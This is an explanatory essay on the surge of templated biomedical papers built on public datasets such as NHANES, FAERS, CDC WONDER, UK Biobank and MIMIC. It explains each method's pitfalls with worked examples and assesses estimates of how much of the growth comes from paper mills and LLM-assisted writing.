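The atlas also shows how little a single link can explain. Even after the Bonferroni correction, body mass index was significantly linked to about 20% of the more than 640 exposures tested. Across the atlas, the typical significant exposure accounted for 0.6% of the variation between people. A paper about one of these exposures will report a real correlation but explain very little about what makes people gain weight. Suchak and colleagues make a similar objection to single-factor studies of depression and heart disease, because both conditions have many interacting causes.

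Research on vitamin D and depression shows how a paper can mistake an effect for a cause, which is called reverse causation. *Vitamin D as a Lifespan Neuroimmune Signal in Psychiatry* describes how depression could lower vitamin D by leading people to go outside less, exercise less or eat worse. A snapshot survey like NHANES can't show which came first, but other kinds of study can provide some evidence.

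One approach uses inherited genetic variants as stand-ins for vitamin D levels and for the tendency to depression, since people have their genes before they become ill. *Relationship between Serum 25(OH)D and Depression* used this approach and found no evidence that low vitamin D causes depression, but did find that depression lowers vitamin D.

Another approach is to give people the vitamin. In the VITAL-DEP trial, researchers randomly assigned 18,353 adults aged 50 or over, none of them depressed at the start, to take vitamin D or a placebo. Over a median of 5.3 years, 609 people in the vitamin D group and 625 in the placebo group developed depression or marked symptoms of it.

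The trial doesn't rule out a benefit for some people. *Effects of vitamin D supplementation on depression in adult women* notes that the trial did not select people who were short of vitamin D, and that their average level was adequate. Ghaemi, Zeraattalab-Motlagh and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of vitamin D supplementation on depression*, pooled randomised trials and found a small improvement in symptoms, although results varied widely between trials. *Serum 25-Hydroxyvitamin D and Depressive Symptoms in a 12-Year Korean Occupational Cohort*, which followed the same workers over time, found extra risk only among those with a severe deficiency. When a worker's vitamin D level changed, their symptoms hardly changed.

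So the link in the NHANES data is probably real, but for most people low vitamin D is more likely to result from depression or accompany it than to cause it. A doctor who read only the single-factor paper could easily conclude that low vitamin D causes depression and recommend supplements.

### Whether the papers still have value

Matt Spick, who worked on the Suchak study, told Times Higher Education that many of the new papers "look scientific but don't hold up under scrutiny". Suchak and colleagues are more cautious in the study itself, writing that they don't intend to criticise individual papers or attribute them to paper mills, and that many of the links remained significant after correction and are of scientific interest. They add that correction may be unnecessary when a paper retests a link that someone else found in a different dataset. They also warn that their narrow search may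 undercount the papers produced by data dredging.

In *More science friction for less science fiction*, a commentary published alongside the study, Byrne and Stender (2025) agree that some of the depression papers could have value. But they want editors and reviewers to look beyond statistical significance and ask whether the hypothesis is plausible and the finding matters.

The most direct defence of this kind of research is *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, by two Japanese academics, Ide and Nakayama (2026). They accept that many of the papers are of questionable quality, but argue that open datasets are useful for early exploratory research, which journals could stifle by being too strict. They think it is hard to say whether one journal improved by raising its rejection rate for such papers from 40% to 94%. They also warn against treating a lack of rigour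 as a sign of bad intent, since this could discourage honest but inexperienced researchers.

The point about intent seems right, because a clinician who has never heard of multiple-testing correction can produce the same paper as a paper mill. Ide and Nakayama also reasonably argue that frequent reuse of a dataset tends to be a sign of its quality, but good data can still be analyzed badly. The 94% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the rejected papers deserved rejection.

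Their case for exploratory work is strongest when a paper is the first to report a link, presents it as a lead to follow up, and states how many other links the authors tested. Formulaic papers often do not meet these conditions. Maupin and colleagues found hundreds that tested the same pair of variables as another NHANES paper. In *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) complain that many studies of this general type have no clear question, or use the language of cause and effect for results that are only exploratory.

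The atlas by Patel and colleagues further weakens the case for single-factor papers, because it supplies thousands of leads at once and reports how many tests were run. It covers measurements such as cholesterol rather than diagnoses such as depression, so exploratory papers on diseases could still be useful. But a researcher could also run those tests together and publish the negative results along with the positive ones.

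## Templates built on genetic, drug-safety, mortality and hospital data

Spick and colleagues found signs of mass-produced papers for nine datasets, including NHANES. Authors use at least one of the others, the Chinese health and retirement survey CHARLS, in much the same way as NHANES, with titles about the association between an index and a disease. They mostly analyse the remaining seven with other methods, which specialists developed to answer real questions and still rely on. But each method can give a wrong answer that looks convincing, and an author filling in a template is unlikely to notice the error.

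### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization is the genetic method that researchers used to check whether low vitamin D causes depression. People inherit their genetic variants largely at random, so a variant that raises cholesterol for life works a little like a trial that assigned its carriers to have high cholesterol. If carriers also get more heart disease, cholesterol is probably one of the causes.

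The data come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many thousands of people to find variants linked to a trait or disease. Researchers usually publish summary results from these studies, listing how strongly each variant is linked to the trait. In two-sample Mendelian randomization, an analyst takes a variant's effect on the exposure (cholesterol, say) from one study and its effect on the disease from another, without seeing individual records. The UK Biobank is among the nine datasets despite its review committee and fees, partly because summary results based on its data are open to everyone.

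The basic calculation is a single division:

effect of exposure on disease = variant's effect on disease / variant's effect on exposure

In a made-up example, each copy of a variant raises cholesterol by 0.2 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.1. One extra unit of cholesterol therefore raises the log odds of heart disease by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, which is an odds ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Studies often repeat this calculation for many variants and average the results.

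*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, Woolf and colleagues, 2024) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The genetic variant must be associated with the exposure, it must not be linked to the disease through a confounder such as ancestry or social class, and it must affect the disease only through the exposure. An analyst can confirm the first assumption from the data, but has to defend the other two with biological knowledge and indirect tests.

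Suppose a species of gut bacteria has no effect on heart disease. A genetic variant raises the level of the bacteria by 0.1 standard deviations, but it also makes blood clot more easily, which raises the log odds of heart disease by 0.03. Dividing 0.03 by 0.1 gives a log odds ratio of 0.3, or an odds ratio of 1.35. This wrongly implies that the bacteria raise the odds of heart disease by 35% per standard deviation.

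If the margin of error on the 0.03 is plus or minus 0.01, the p-value is about four in a billion. As in the cadmium example, neither a multiple-testing correction nor a larger study would remove the error. The error is larger when the variant affects the exposure only weakly. If the variant raised the bacteria by only 0.05, the ratio would be 0.6 and the false odds ratio would be 1.82.

Burgess and colleagues consider gut bacteria an implausible exposure for this method because the known genetic predictors lie in regions, such as the blood-group gene ABO, that affect many other traits. They also object to air pollution, because some datasets, including the UK Biobank, estimate a person's exposure from their home address. A variant that "predicts" pollution is then more likely to be a marker of social status than a cause of breathing dirtier air. Studies of such exposures can be useless even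 if they follow every reporting guideline.

Their example of a sound use is alcohol. Variants in two genes, ALDH2 and ADH1B, change how the body breaks alcohol down, so there is a biological reason for them to affect drinking. Researchers also tested whether the variants cause disease by some other route. East Asian women drink much less than East Asian men, so if the variants act through alcohol, they should be linked to disease in men but not in women. Researchers found this pattern for oesophageal cancer and blood pressure. Designing the test required knowing both how the variants work and how drinking habits differ between men and women.

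Mendelian randomization papers can be mass-produced without much thought, because web tools let a user pick an exposure and an outcome and run the whole analysis at the press of a button. *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings* (Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith, 2024) advises editors to reject any paper that reports only two-sample results with no supporting evidence, and it includes a template that reviewers can use to recommend rejection. Its main argument is that anyone can already look up the result for any exposure and outcome in a large public database, so a paper that reports one pair adds nothing.

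Davey Smith co-wrote the first extended account of Mendelian randomization and has spent much of his career on the method. He and his colleagues are defending it. It reproduced the known benefit of statins and correctly predicted that raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, would not help.

Hemani, Stender and colleagues gave a similar warning in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, published in the European Journal of Epidemiology in November 2025. They looked through about 100 of the newest papers and judged that the large majority showed signs of low quality. Many tested pairs of variables that there was little reason to study, and others had plain errors. Hemani and colleagues cite a critique of a two-sample study of vitamin D and miscarriage that used inaccurate measures of its outcomes.

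Hemani and colleagues also had usage figures for OpenGWAS, a platform that automates these analyses. It went from about 20,000 users a year in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025, and searches per user rose greatly. The researchers suspect that some users are running searches until they get a positive result, but larger, legitimate projects could also increase searches per user.

Hemani and colleagues see some benefits in automation. It has probably reduced simple mistakes, such as combining two datasets incorrectly, and it lets researchers with few resources do genetic work. Some of the formulaic papers may come from newcomers to the field rather than paper mills, although Hemani and colleagues reproduce an advertisement from a company that sells Mendelian randomization papers.

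They also describe a hybrid template, in which authors test a link in NHANES and then run Mendelian randomization on the same question. Combining two methods with different weaknesses is good practice in principle, but a second method doesn't help if the question is meaningless. An author who can run hundreds of pairs through both methods can also select one that passes both.

The best-known failure of Mendelian randomization involved a new, complicated method and a prestigious journal. In 2021, a study in The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology used the method to look for effects that differ between people with low and high vitamin D, and its results suggested a substantial benefit for heart disease and mortality. Other researchers then ran a simple check that should have been done before publication. They tried the method on outcomes that vitamin D can't change, and according to Stender and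 colleagues, it indicated that vitamin D affects people's age and chromosomal sex. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version that found no effect.

Hemani and colleagues compare this to an earlier flood of weak systematic reviews, the studies that gather and weigh all the research on a question. The analysis they cite for that flood dates from 2013, so LLMs didn't cause it. Good systematic reviews are still important despite that flood, which gives some hope for Mendelian randomization.

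### Drug-safety reports

Health professionals, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its database of these reports, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), held 31.8 million records in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). The FDA moved the data to a new system, AEMS, on 11 March 2026, but most published studies use the old name. In a press release, the FDA promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, and to provide better tools for retrieving them with software. This should help drug-safety researchers, but it will also make the template easier to automate.

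The database doesn't record how many people took a drug without any trouble, so it can't show how common a side effect is. Analysts instead ask whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one of the most common measures is the reporting odds ratio. Here is a made-up example:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
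|---|---|---|
| The drug | 10 (a) | 990 (b) |
| All other drugs | 5,000 (c) | 995,000 (d) |

reporting odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

For these numbers, the ratio is (10 / 990) / (5,000 / 995,000), or about 2.0. Reports for this drug are about twice as likely to mention the event as reports for other drugs.

A signal usually requires at least three reports (some analysts require five) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). In this example, the interval runs from 1.08 to 3.75, so the result qualifies. With nine reports instead of ten, the interval would include 1 and the result would not qualify.

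Now suppose a newspaper covers the suspected side effect, and ten more patients who had the event send in reports they would not otherwise have sent. The reporting odds ratio becomes (20 / 990) / (5,000 / 995,000), or about 4.0, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.3. The ratio has doubled even though the drug has not harmed anyone else.

Specialists call this notoriety bias. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew over severe muscle damage. Reports of the same damage then rose for other statins. They add that recent studies have found this bias to matter less than once thought, so it would be wrong to dismiss every signal about a drug that has been in the news. A careful author will still check whether the reports came before or after the publicity. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a FAERS study of antidepressants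 in children and adolescents, lists this bias among its limitations and warns that people may be more likely to report striking events such as suicidal behaviour.

The disease a drug treats can also produce a signal. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, told Retraction Watch about a paper that reported pulmonary hypertension as an adverse event linked to sildenafil. Anyone who knew the drug would have caught the error, because doctors prescribe sildenafil for pulmonary hypertension. Many of the people taking it therefore already have the disease, and it ends up in their reports.

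Other cases are harder to spot. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) mentions unjustified alarm over pancreatitis in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug could show a safety signal for pancreatitis even if it didn't cause it.

Calculating the ratio is only an early step in a sound study. Cutroneo and colleagues say the idea for a study should come from clinical practice, for example from a few similar cases that the way the drug works could plausibly explain. Researchers should then check whether the side effect is already known and read the individual reports to see whether the timing and medical history fit. But the public files leave out the written case descriptions to protect patients' privacy, and outside researchers may need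 a freedom-of-information request to get them. Someone with only the public files can calculate thousands of ratios in an afternoon but can't do much of the checking needed to interpret them.

Spontaneous reports are best suited to rare events that drugs often cause, such as torsades de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm. They are much worse for common events. Few doctors who see a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis will suspect the painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that health records could have revealed the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib in 2000 or 2001, about four years before the danger showed up in spontaneous reports. A paper that finds no signal in these reports is therefore weak evidence that a drug is safe.

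Many published studies ignore these limits. Fusaroli and colleagues cite estimates that more than 66% of disproportionality analyses over-interpreted their results, for instance by claiming that the drug caused the event, and that more than 75% left out details needed to repeat the work.

Khouri and other specialists warn in the preprint *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025) that many recent FAERS papers are hard to distinguish from known paper-mill articles. Khouri told Retraction Watch that the papers often use several statistical methods where one would do, and include a plot that shows the time to onset twice. They also tend to include a flow chart of data selection, but this is poor evidence because the reporting guideline that Fusaroli and colleagues helped write recommends considering one. The most telling feature on Khouri's list is the lack of a research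 question.

The same data have led to useful discoveries. Khouri cites pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. A disproportionality analysis suggested that it might raise the risk of bladder cancer, further studies supported this, and the drug's label changed. He estimates that perhaps 60 to 70% of label changes made after a drug goes on sale come from databases like FAERS.

A signal can be worth following up even when it turns out to be false. The FDA received reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs. It needed better data because, as it explained in January 2024, the reports often contained limited information and other factors could influence such events (FDA, 2024).

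The FDA checked reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs against other data, which a formulaic paper would not have done. It reviewed 91 trials, in which 60,338 people took the drugs and 47,572 took a placebo, and found no increased risk (The Washington Times, 2026). Another check used insurance claims and health records from 2,243,138 people who had just started either a GLP-1 drug or a different type of diabetes drug, and found that those on GLP-1 drugs were no more likely to harm themselves (The Medical Letter). In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels (FDA, 2026).

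### Death certificates and global estimates

The case against the remaining templates is less specific. Spick and colleagues counted papers and compared titles, but they did not review individual papers or single out a bad example for any of these datasets. Some of the best evidence about the weaknesses comes from the limitations sections of papers that use the data.

CDC WONDER is a website where anyone can count American deaths by cause, year, age, sex and place. The data come from death certificates, which can each list up to 20 causes, according to *Epidemiological trends in infant mortality related to necrotizing enterocolitis*. The user picks a disease and downloads the death rate for each year. The rate is usually age-adjusted, meaning it is calculated as if the population had the same mix of ages as a standard population. Without this adjustment, deaths from most diseases would seem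 to rise because the population is getting older.

The user then feeds the rates into Joinpoint, a free program from the US National Cancer Institute. It fits straight lines to the logarithm of the rate:

log(rate) = a + b × year

The yearly change is e^b − 1, so if b is 0.03, the death rate is rising by about 3% a year. Joinpoint can also search for years in which the slope changes. Spick and colleagues found that most CDC WONDER studies used Joinpoint and the same workflow. An author can produce another paper just by changing the disease or choosing two diseases that appear on the same death certificate. With 100 common conditions, there are 4,950 possible pairs.

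The difficulty is in knowing what a trend means, since the website and the program do nearly all of the arithmetic. If 10,000 people with heart failure die every year, and doctors list kidney disease on 10% of their death certificates in 2010 and 15% in 2020, deaths involving both conditions rise from 1,000 to 1,500, or by 50%. The certificates can't show whether more patients had kidney disease or whether doctors tested for it or wrote it down more often.

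Researchers who use the data acknowledge this. *Fatal Cardiogenic Shock in Patients with Heart Failure* says that changes in how doctors diagnosed and recorded heart failure after a 2013 guideline may have contributed to the rise it found. *Trends and disparities in intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma mortality in the United States, 1999–2024*, on a cancer of the bile ducts, says its trend could reflect more cases, worse survival, better diagnosis or changes in coding. *National trends and demographic disparities in mortality* counted death certificates that listed both chronic lung disease and a substance use disorder, and says the data can't show whether either condition contributed to the other.

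A study that can't be used to distinguish a change in health from a change in record-keeping is mostly a starting point for other research, and a few hundred more like it won't bring researchers any closer to an answer. These papers are open about their limits, and it would be unfair to call them worthless for that.

CDC WONDER is well suited to questions that need only a count, such as how many newborns die with necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease. A single hospital sees too few of these deaths to detect a national trend. The study of them calls the deaths "related" to the disease because the death certificates list it, but not always as the main cause. Deciding on the analysis in advance also helps. *Heart Failure Mortality Before and After COVID-19* had only six years of data, and it specified beforehand that one straight line would be fitted to the main groups instead of letting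 the program search for points where the trend changed.

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much death and illness each disease causes in each country, and anyone can download the results. A typical paper using them takes one disease, describes its trend since about 1990, and compares regions, sexes and age groups. Such a paper analyses estimates from statistical models rather than raw data. The study needs these models because many countries have few reliable records of who died of what.

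This can mislead anyone who treats the estimates as observations. If a country has no good data on a disease, the model fills the gap with other information, such as data from neighbouring countries or related trends. An author may then report as a finding that the disease followed the regional pattern, when the model put that pattern there. A very small p-value for the trend would mean little, because the smoothness of the line comes partly from the model.

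The estimates are useful for their intended purposes, such as helping a health ministry see whether stroke or road accidents cause the loss of more years of life. But the study already publishes the figures for each disease. A paper that just describes them has the same weakness as the two-sample genetic papers, because a reader could look up the result.

### Hospital records

TriNetX is a network of electronic health records that universities, large hospitals and drug companies pay to use. Unlike the other eight datasets, it is not open, and the growth in papers using it is mainly American. The subscription fee evidently doesn't deter researchers whose institutions have already paid it. Spick and colleagues describe many of the publications as aimed at conferences and produced in medical schools.

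The template compares two groups of patients, such as people with diabetes who took a certain drug and those who did not. The groups usually differ to begin with, so the analyst calculates a propensity score for each patient, which is the probability of getting the drug given characteristics such as age, sex and other diseases. The analyst then pairs each treated patient with an untreated one who has a similar score, and compares what happened to the two groups.

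Matching can balance groups only on variables in the records. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people who took a useless drug are matched with 1,000 who did not. Doctors tended not to give the drug to frail patients, so 20% of the treated group are frail, compared with 40% of the untreated group, but frailty is not in the records. If 20% of frail people and 5% of everyone else die within a year, there will be 80 deaths in the treated group and 110 in the untreated group. The useless drug appears to cut deaths by 27%. The table comparing the groups would still show them as well balanced, because it would include only the variables that the analyst matched on.

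Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing two drugs that doctors give to similar patients, and by starting follow-up when each patient begins treatment. The self-harm study of GLP-1 drugs did this with a different set of health records, comparing two groups who had just started a drug for the same kind of condition. TriNetX can support studies of the same design, and its size makes it valuable for studying rare diseases and rare side effects. But researchers need to know which drugs are fair comparisons and why a doctor would choose one over the other.

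MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, contains detailed records of intensive care patients from a hospital in Boston. Researchers need credentials to use it, but access is otherwise free. A growing share of the papers that use it have titles about mortality. In the simplest version of the template, an author picks a diagnosis, such as sepsis, and a blood test result or the ratio of two results, and shows that it predicts which patients die.

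Almost any blood abnormality in very sick patients will predict death to some extent, so a statistically significant result is easy to get and may be of no use. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients die, and that a marker is high in 55% of those who die and 50% of those who survive. The odds ratio is 1.22 and the p-value is about 0.003, which is strong enough to publish. But the risk of death is 10.9% for patients with a high marker and 9.1% for the rest, a difference too small to change how a doctor would treat them.

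A better measure is how often the marker gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. This marker does so 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. Intensive care units already use severity scores that do far better, so a new marker is useful only if it improves on them.

A prediction model also has to work at hospitals other than the one where it was built. A model built on one hospital's patients can reflect practices specific to that hospital, such as which patients its doctors choose to test. Researchers usually address this by testing the finished model on patients from other hospitals, which they can do with public datasets such as the eICU database. MIMIC is well suited to developing such models and to comparing new ones with the scores that hospitals already use. If a model might guide treatment, researchers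 also have to make sure that it uses only information a doctor would have at the time. A test taken on a patient's last day may predict death very well, but the result comes too late to help the patient.

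## How many such papers there are, and how far AI explains them

The main estimate of the number of formulaic papers, by Spick and colleagues, is indirect, because nobody has read enough of them to count them one by one. It compares the number of papers on each dataset with the number expected from the earlier trend. This measures how unusual the growth has been, not how many of the papers are bad.

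### Papers above the trend

Spick and colleagues chose 36 health and biomedical datasets from their own knowledge of the field. On 3 January 2026, they searched OpenAlex, a free index of research, for articles from 2014 to 2025 that named one of the datasets in the title or abstract. They kept 31 of the datasets. They dropped four that had too few papers to analyse, and an American project called All of Us because researchers had only recently gained access to its data.

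For each of these, they fitted a forecast to the yearly totals from 2014 to 2022, a period they considered largely free of LLM influence. The method, ARIMA, estimates how closely each year's change in the total follows the previous year's change, and adjusts for its own recent errors. If the number of papers on a dataset had gone from 100 to 120 to 140, it would predict roughly 160 for the following year. It also gives a 95% interval, the range that should contain the real number 95% of the time if the old pattern continues.

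Nine of the 31 datasets had 2025 totals above this range. About one would be expected to by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain nine. Those nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, three times the 7,655 in 2022. The forecast was for growth to about 11,400. The other 11,577 papers, half of the 2025 total, are the excess publications.

| Dataset | Growth, 2022 to 2025 | Country with the largest increase | Its papers in 2022 | Its papers in 2025 |
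|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | 17.4-fold | Pakistan | 1 | 553 |
| TriNetX | 8.0-fold | United States | 205 | 1,309 |
| FAERS | 5.6-fold | China | 102 | 843 |
| FinnGen | 5.5-fold | China | 76 | 569 |
| Global Burden of Disease | 3.2-fold | China | 427 | 2,389 |
| CHARLS | 2.9-fold | China | 442 | 1,208 |
| NHANES | 2.4-fold | China | 856 | 4,043 |
| UK Biobank | 2.3-fold | China | 463 | 1,596 |
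| MIMIC | 2.3-fold | China | 381 | 1,017 |

(FinnGen is a Finnish genetic study. Authors mostly use its public summary results for Mendelian randomization.)

Medical publishing has been growing overall, so Spick and colleagues also searched for "genomics" as a control. Genomics had its own flood of unreliable results years ago, and researchers in the field adopted stricter standards in response. Papers mentioning genomics increased 1.4-fold over the same three years, and the median increase across the datasets on the original list was 1.2-fold.

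The titles also became more alike. "Trends" appeared in 20% of CDC WONDER titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025. "Index" rose from 6% to 17% of NHANES titles, and "propensity", as in propensity score matching, rose from 5% to 16% of TriNetX titles. No word's share of the genomics titles changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. Some of the changes are harmless. "MIMIC-IV", which became much more common in MIMIC titles, is the name of the newer version of the dataset.

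This evidence is weakest for the UK Biobank, where the largest change was only 4 percentage points, for the word "risk". The next largest was for "plasma", which rose from almost no titles to 4% of them, probably because the Biobank released data on proteins in blood plasma in 2023.

China's share of the papers on the nine datasets rose from 27% to 45%, and its annual output rose by 8,679 papers. The American share fell from 25% to 19%, but the number of American papers still rose by 2,408, and TriNetX accounted for 1,104 of those. Pakistan had the next largest increase, with 708 more papers, mostly on CDC WONDER, followed by the United Kingdom with 383 and India with 264. Outside China, output on the nine datasets grew 1.9-fold, still faster than genomics.

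The excess of 11,577 papers is the difference between two totals, so nobody can use it to tell which of the 23,005 papers are in excess or which are bad. A careful TriNetX study of a rare side effect counts the same as a template with a new drug name. The expected half must also contain some formulaic papers, since authors were already writing them before 2023. The forecast for each dataset rests on only nine yearly totals, and because it projects from recent yearly changes, a literature that had been growing by a steady percentage could exceed it without anything being wrong.

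The count may also be too low, because the search misses papers that name their dataset only in the methods section. In January 2026, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues reported 2,123 CDC WONDER papers in OpenAlex in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*. A looser Google Scholar search for "CDC WONDER", "trends" and "disparities" returned 7,210 results.

The figures also depend on the choice of datasets and years. In a July 2025 preprint, Spick and colleagues examined 34 datasets, flagged five, and estimated an excess of about 5,000 papers for 2024. In that version, China's output had grown 9.5-fold since 2021, compared with 1.2-fold for the rest of the world. The final version used a different index and a later starting year, and it also flagged CDC WONDER and TriNetX, where most of the growth came from other countries. These changes made the gap between China and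 the rest of the world much smaller.

### How many papers show signs of an LLM

Holzwarth and colleagues used a different method to estimate that 89% of papers from December 2025 involved an LLM. They analysed almost 1.2 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's full-text archive, and tracked 379 words that had become suspiciously common, including showy words like "delves" and plain ones like "these". Their estimate for the whole of 2025 was 77%, up from 52% in 2024 and 19% in 2023.

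From the trend between 2018 and 2022, the researchers expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these". In fact, 50% did. They turned this gap into a minimum for the share of abstracts that an LLM had touched:

minimum share = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

They divide by 1 − 0.33 because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and an LLM's effect can't show up in those. The result, 25%, is a minimum because the calculation assumes that an LLM always uses the word. If LLMs use it only some of the time, they must have been used on more than 25% of abstracts to cause the same rise.

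To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted papers that contained at least one word from a longer list. Nearly every LLM-assisted paper will contain at least one of these words, so the minimum rises towards the true share. They tried lists of different lengths and used the highest reliable result as their estimate. In a simulation where the true share was known, the method's estimate was within 2 percentage points of it.

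Earlier estimates were much lower, mostly because they were cruder lower bounds. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The new method gives 31% for abstracts from that year, and more for full papers, where there are more places to use an LLM. Dmitry Kobak, who worked on both studies, at first thought the new numbers must be a mistake, according to 王. But they are consistent with a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used LLMs to help with writing.

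The method assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its old trend. People who read a lot of LLM text may start to write like it, which would make the estimate too high. Others now avoid the telltale words, which would make it too low.

Like other detection tools, the method can't distinguish AI editing from full AI generation, because both leave the same words in the text. It also works only for large groups of papers. A third of abstracts would have contained "these" without AI, so finding the word in a single abstract doesn't show whether AI was used.

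Signs of LLM use are not a good sign of poor work either. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* compared 69,209 health informatics papers and found that those with LLM-assisted writing had similar visibility and impact to the others. (The comparison, in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), doesn't show that the findings were equally sound, since people can cite a wrong paper as readily as a right one.)

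Neither Spick's team nor Holzwarth's measured LLM use in papers on the nine datasets, and a high figure would not by itself show that LLMs caused the growth in those papers. In 2025, 82% of Chinese papers in PubMed Central showed signs of LLM use, compared with 39% of American and 28% of British ones. Even if LLMs had caused none of the growth in NHANES papers, about 3,300 of China's 4,043 would show these signs if the researchers who wrote them used LLMs as much as other Chinese researchers did. It would be useful to compare LLM use in formulaic papers with LLM use in other papers from the same country and year.

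### The flagged cancer papers

The cancer study in KFF's bulletin, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), looked for papers that resemble known paper-mill products. The researchers used BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model that is good at classifying text. They gave it the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had linked to paper mills, and of 2,202 papers they presumed to be genuine. They trained the model on 70% of these and used the rest to tune and test it.

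In the first test, the model flagged 87% of the paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. The second test used about 6,200 papers that the model had not processed before, including suspected fakes identified by image experts. It again flagged 87% of the fakes, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the genuine papers. The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them.

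When most papers are genuine, even a small error rate can make many of the model's flags wrong. Suppose 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills. Out of 1,000 papers, the model would catch 87 of the 100 fakes and, at a 4% error rate, wrongly flag 36 of the 900 genuine ones. About 30% of its flags would be wrong, as Scancar and colleagues point out. If the share were 3%, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, about 60% of the flags would be wrong.

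The real error rate could be higher than 4%. The presumed genuine papers came mostly from four elite journals, Nordic research groups and highly cited Taiwanese work, and an ordinary paper from a busy hospital may look more like a paper-mill product than these do. Scancar and colleagues also worried that the model might have learned to recognise Chinese scientific English. They were somewhat reassured that 90% of the fakes it missed had Chinese first authors, but they couldn't rule out this possibility.

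A flagged paper may therefore come from a mill, or it may be honest work that a mill copied. Its authors may also have unknowingly borrowed phrases from a mill's paper, or the model may be wrong.

These papers can't simply be added to the 11,577. The model flagged more than 10% of papers in laboratory cancer biology but less than 2% in epidemiology, the field that includes NHANES and CDC WONDER papers. It was trained on an older kind of paper and would probably miss a formulaic one based on a health survey.

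### Testing the explanations against the timing

Some of the growth began before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, which suggests that LLMs didn't start it. The single-factor NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues collected rose from about four a year to 33 in 2022. *The rise of Mendelian randomization for exploring disease causality* counted 514 papers using that method in 2018 and 1,670 in 2022, a rise of about 34% a year. The number of flagged cancer papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly, although Scancar and colleagues suggest that paper mills may have switched to new templates the model doesn't recognise.

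Growth sped up afterwards. The number of Mendelian randomization papers has almost doubled each year since 2022, to just over 6,500 in 2024, according to *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One* (Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden, 2025). The two counts come from different searches, so their growth rates are only roughly comparable, but the difference between the rates is large.

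Papers using these datasets also began to exceed their expected numbers at different times. For NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease study, this happened in 2023. Review usually takes months, so authors must have written many of that year's papers before ChatGPT existed or soon after. Only 19% of biomedical papers from 2023 showed signs of LLM use. The share may have been higher among formulaic papers, but LLMs are still an unlikely explanation for the start of the rise in these three datasets. LLMs better explain the later rises in FAERS, which broke from its trend in 2024, and in CDC WONDER and TriNetX, which accelerated most in 2025, when LLM use was far more common and the tools could do more of the analysis.

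Further evidence that LLMs increase output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), who found in three large preprint repositories that researchers who used LLMs produced manuscripts faster. But everyone had access to the same tools, and the number of papers on most datasets hardly increased. Papers on CHARLS, the Chinese survey of older people, nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while papers on its close counterparts in the United States (HRS) and Europe (SHARE) stayed level. An LLM can write about any of the three equally well, so something else must have drawn authors to CHARLS.

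**Easier access** to data, which Fusaroli and colleagues give as the reason for the growth in drug-safety papers, explains only part of the growth across databases. It clearly helps, since an author can't mass-produce papers from data that take a year to obtain. But CDC WONDER has been online since 1995, and papers using it rose from only 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. Papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, another well-known public resource, fell by 20% between 2022 and 2025. Papers using TriNetX increased eightfold, even though it is behind a paywall.

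Better tools for using the data are a more plausible trigger than the data themselves. Hemani and colleagues report that about 90% of the growth in users of OpenGWAS, the Mendelian randomization platform, came from China. The platform automated analyses before ChatGPT was released, so it could have started a rise that LLMs later accelerated.

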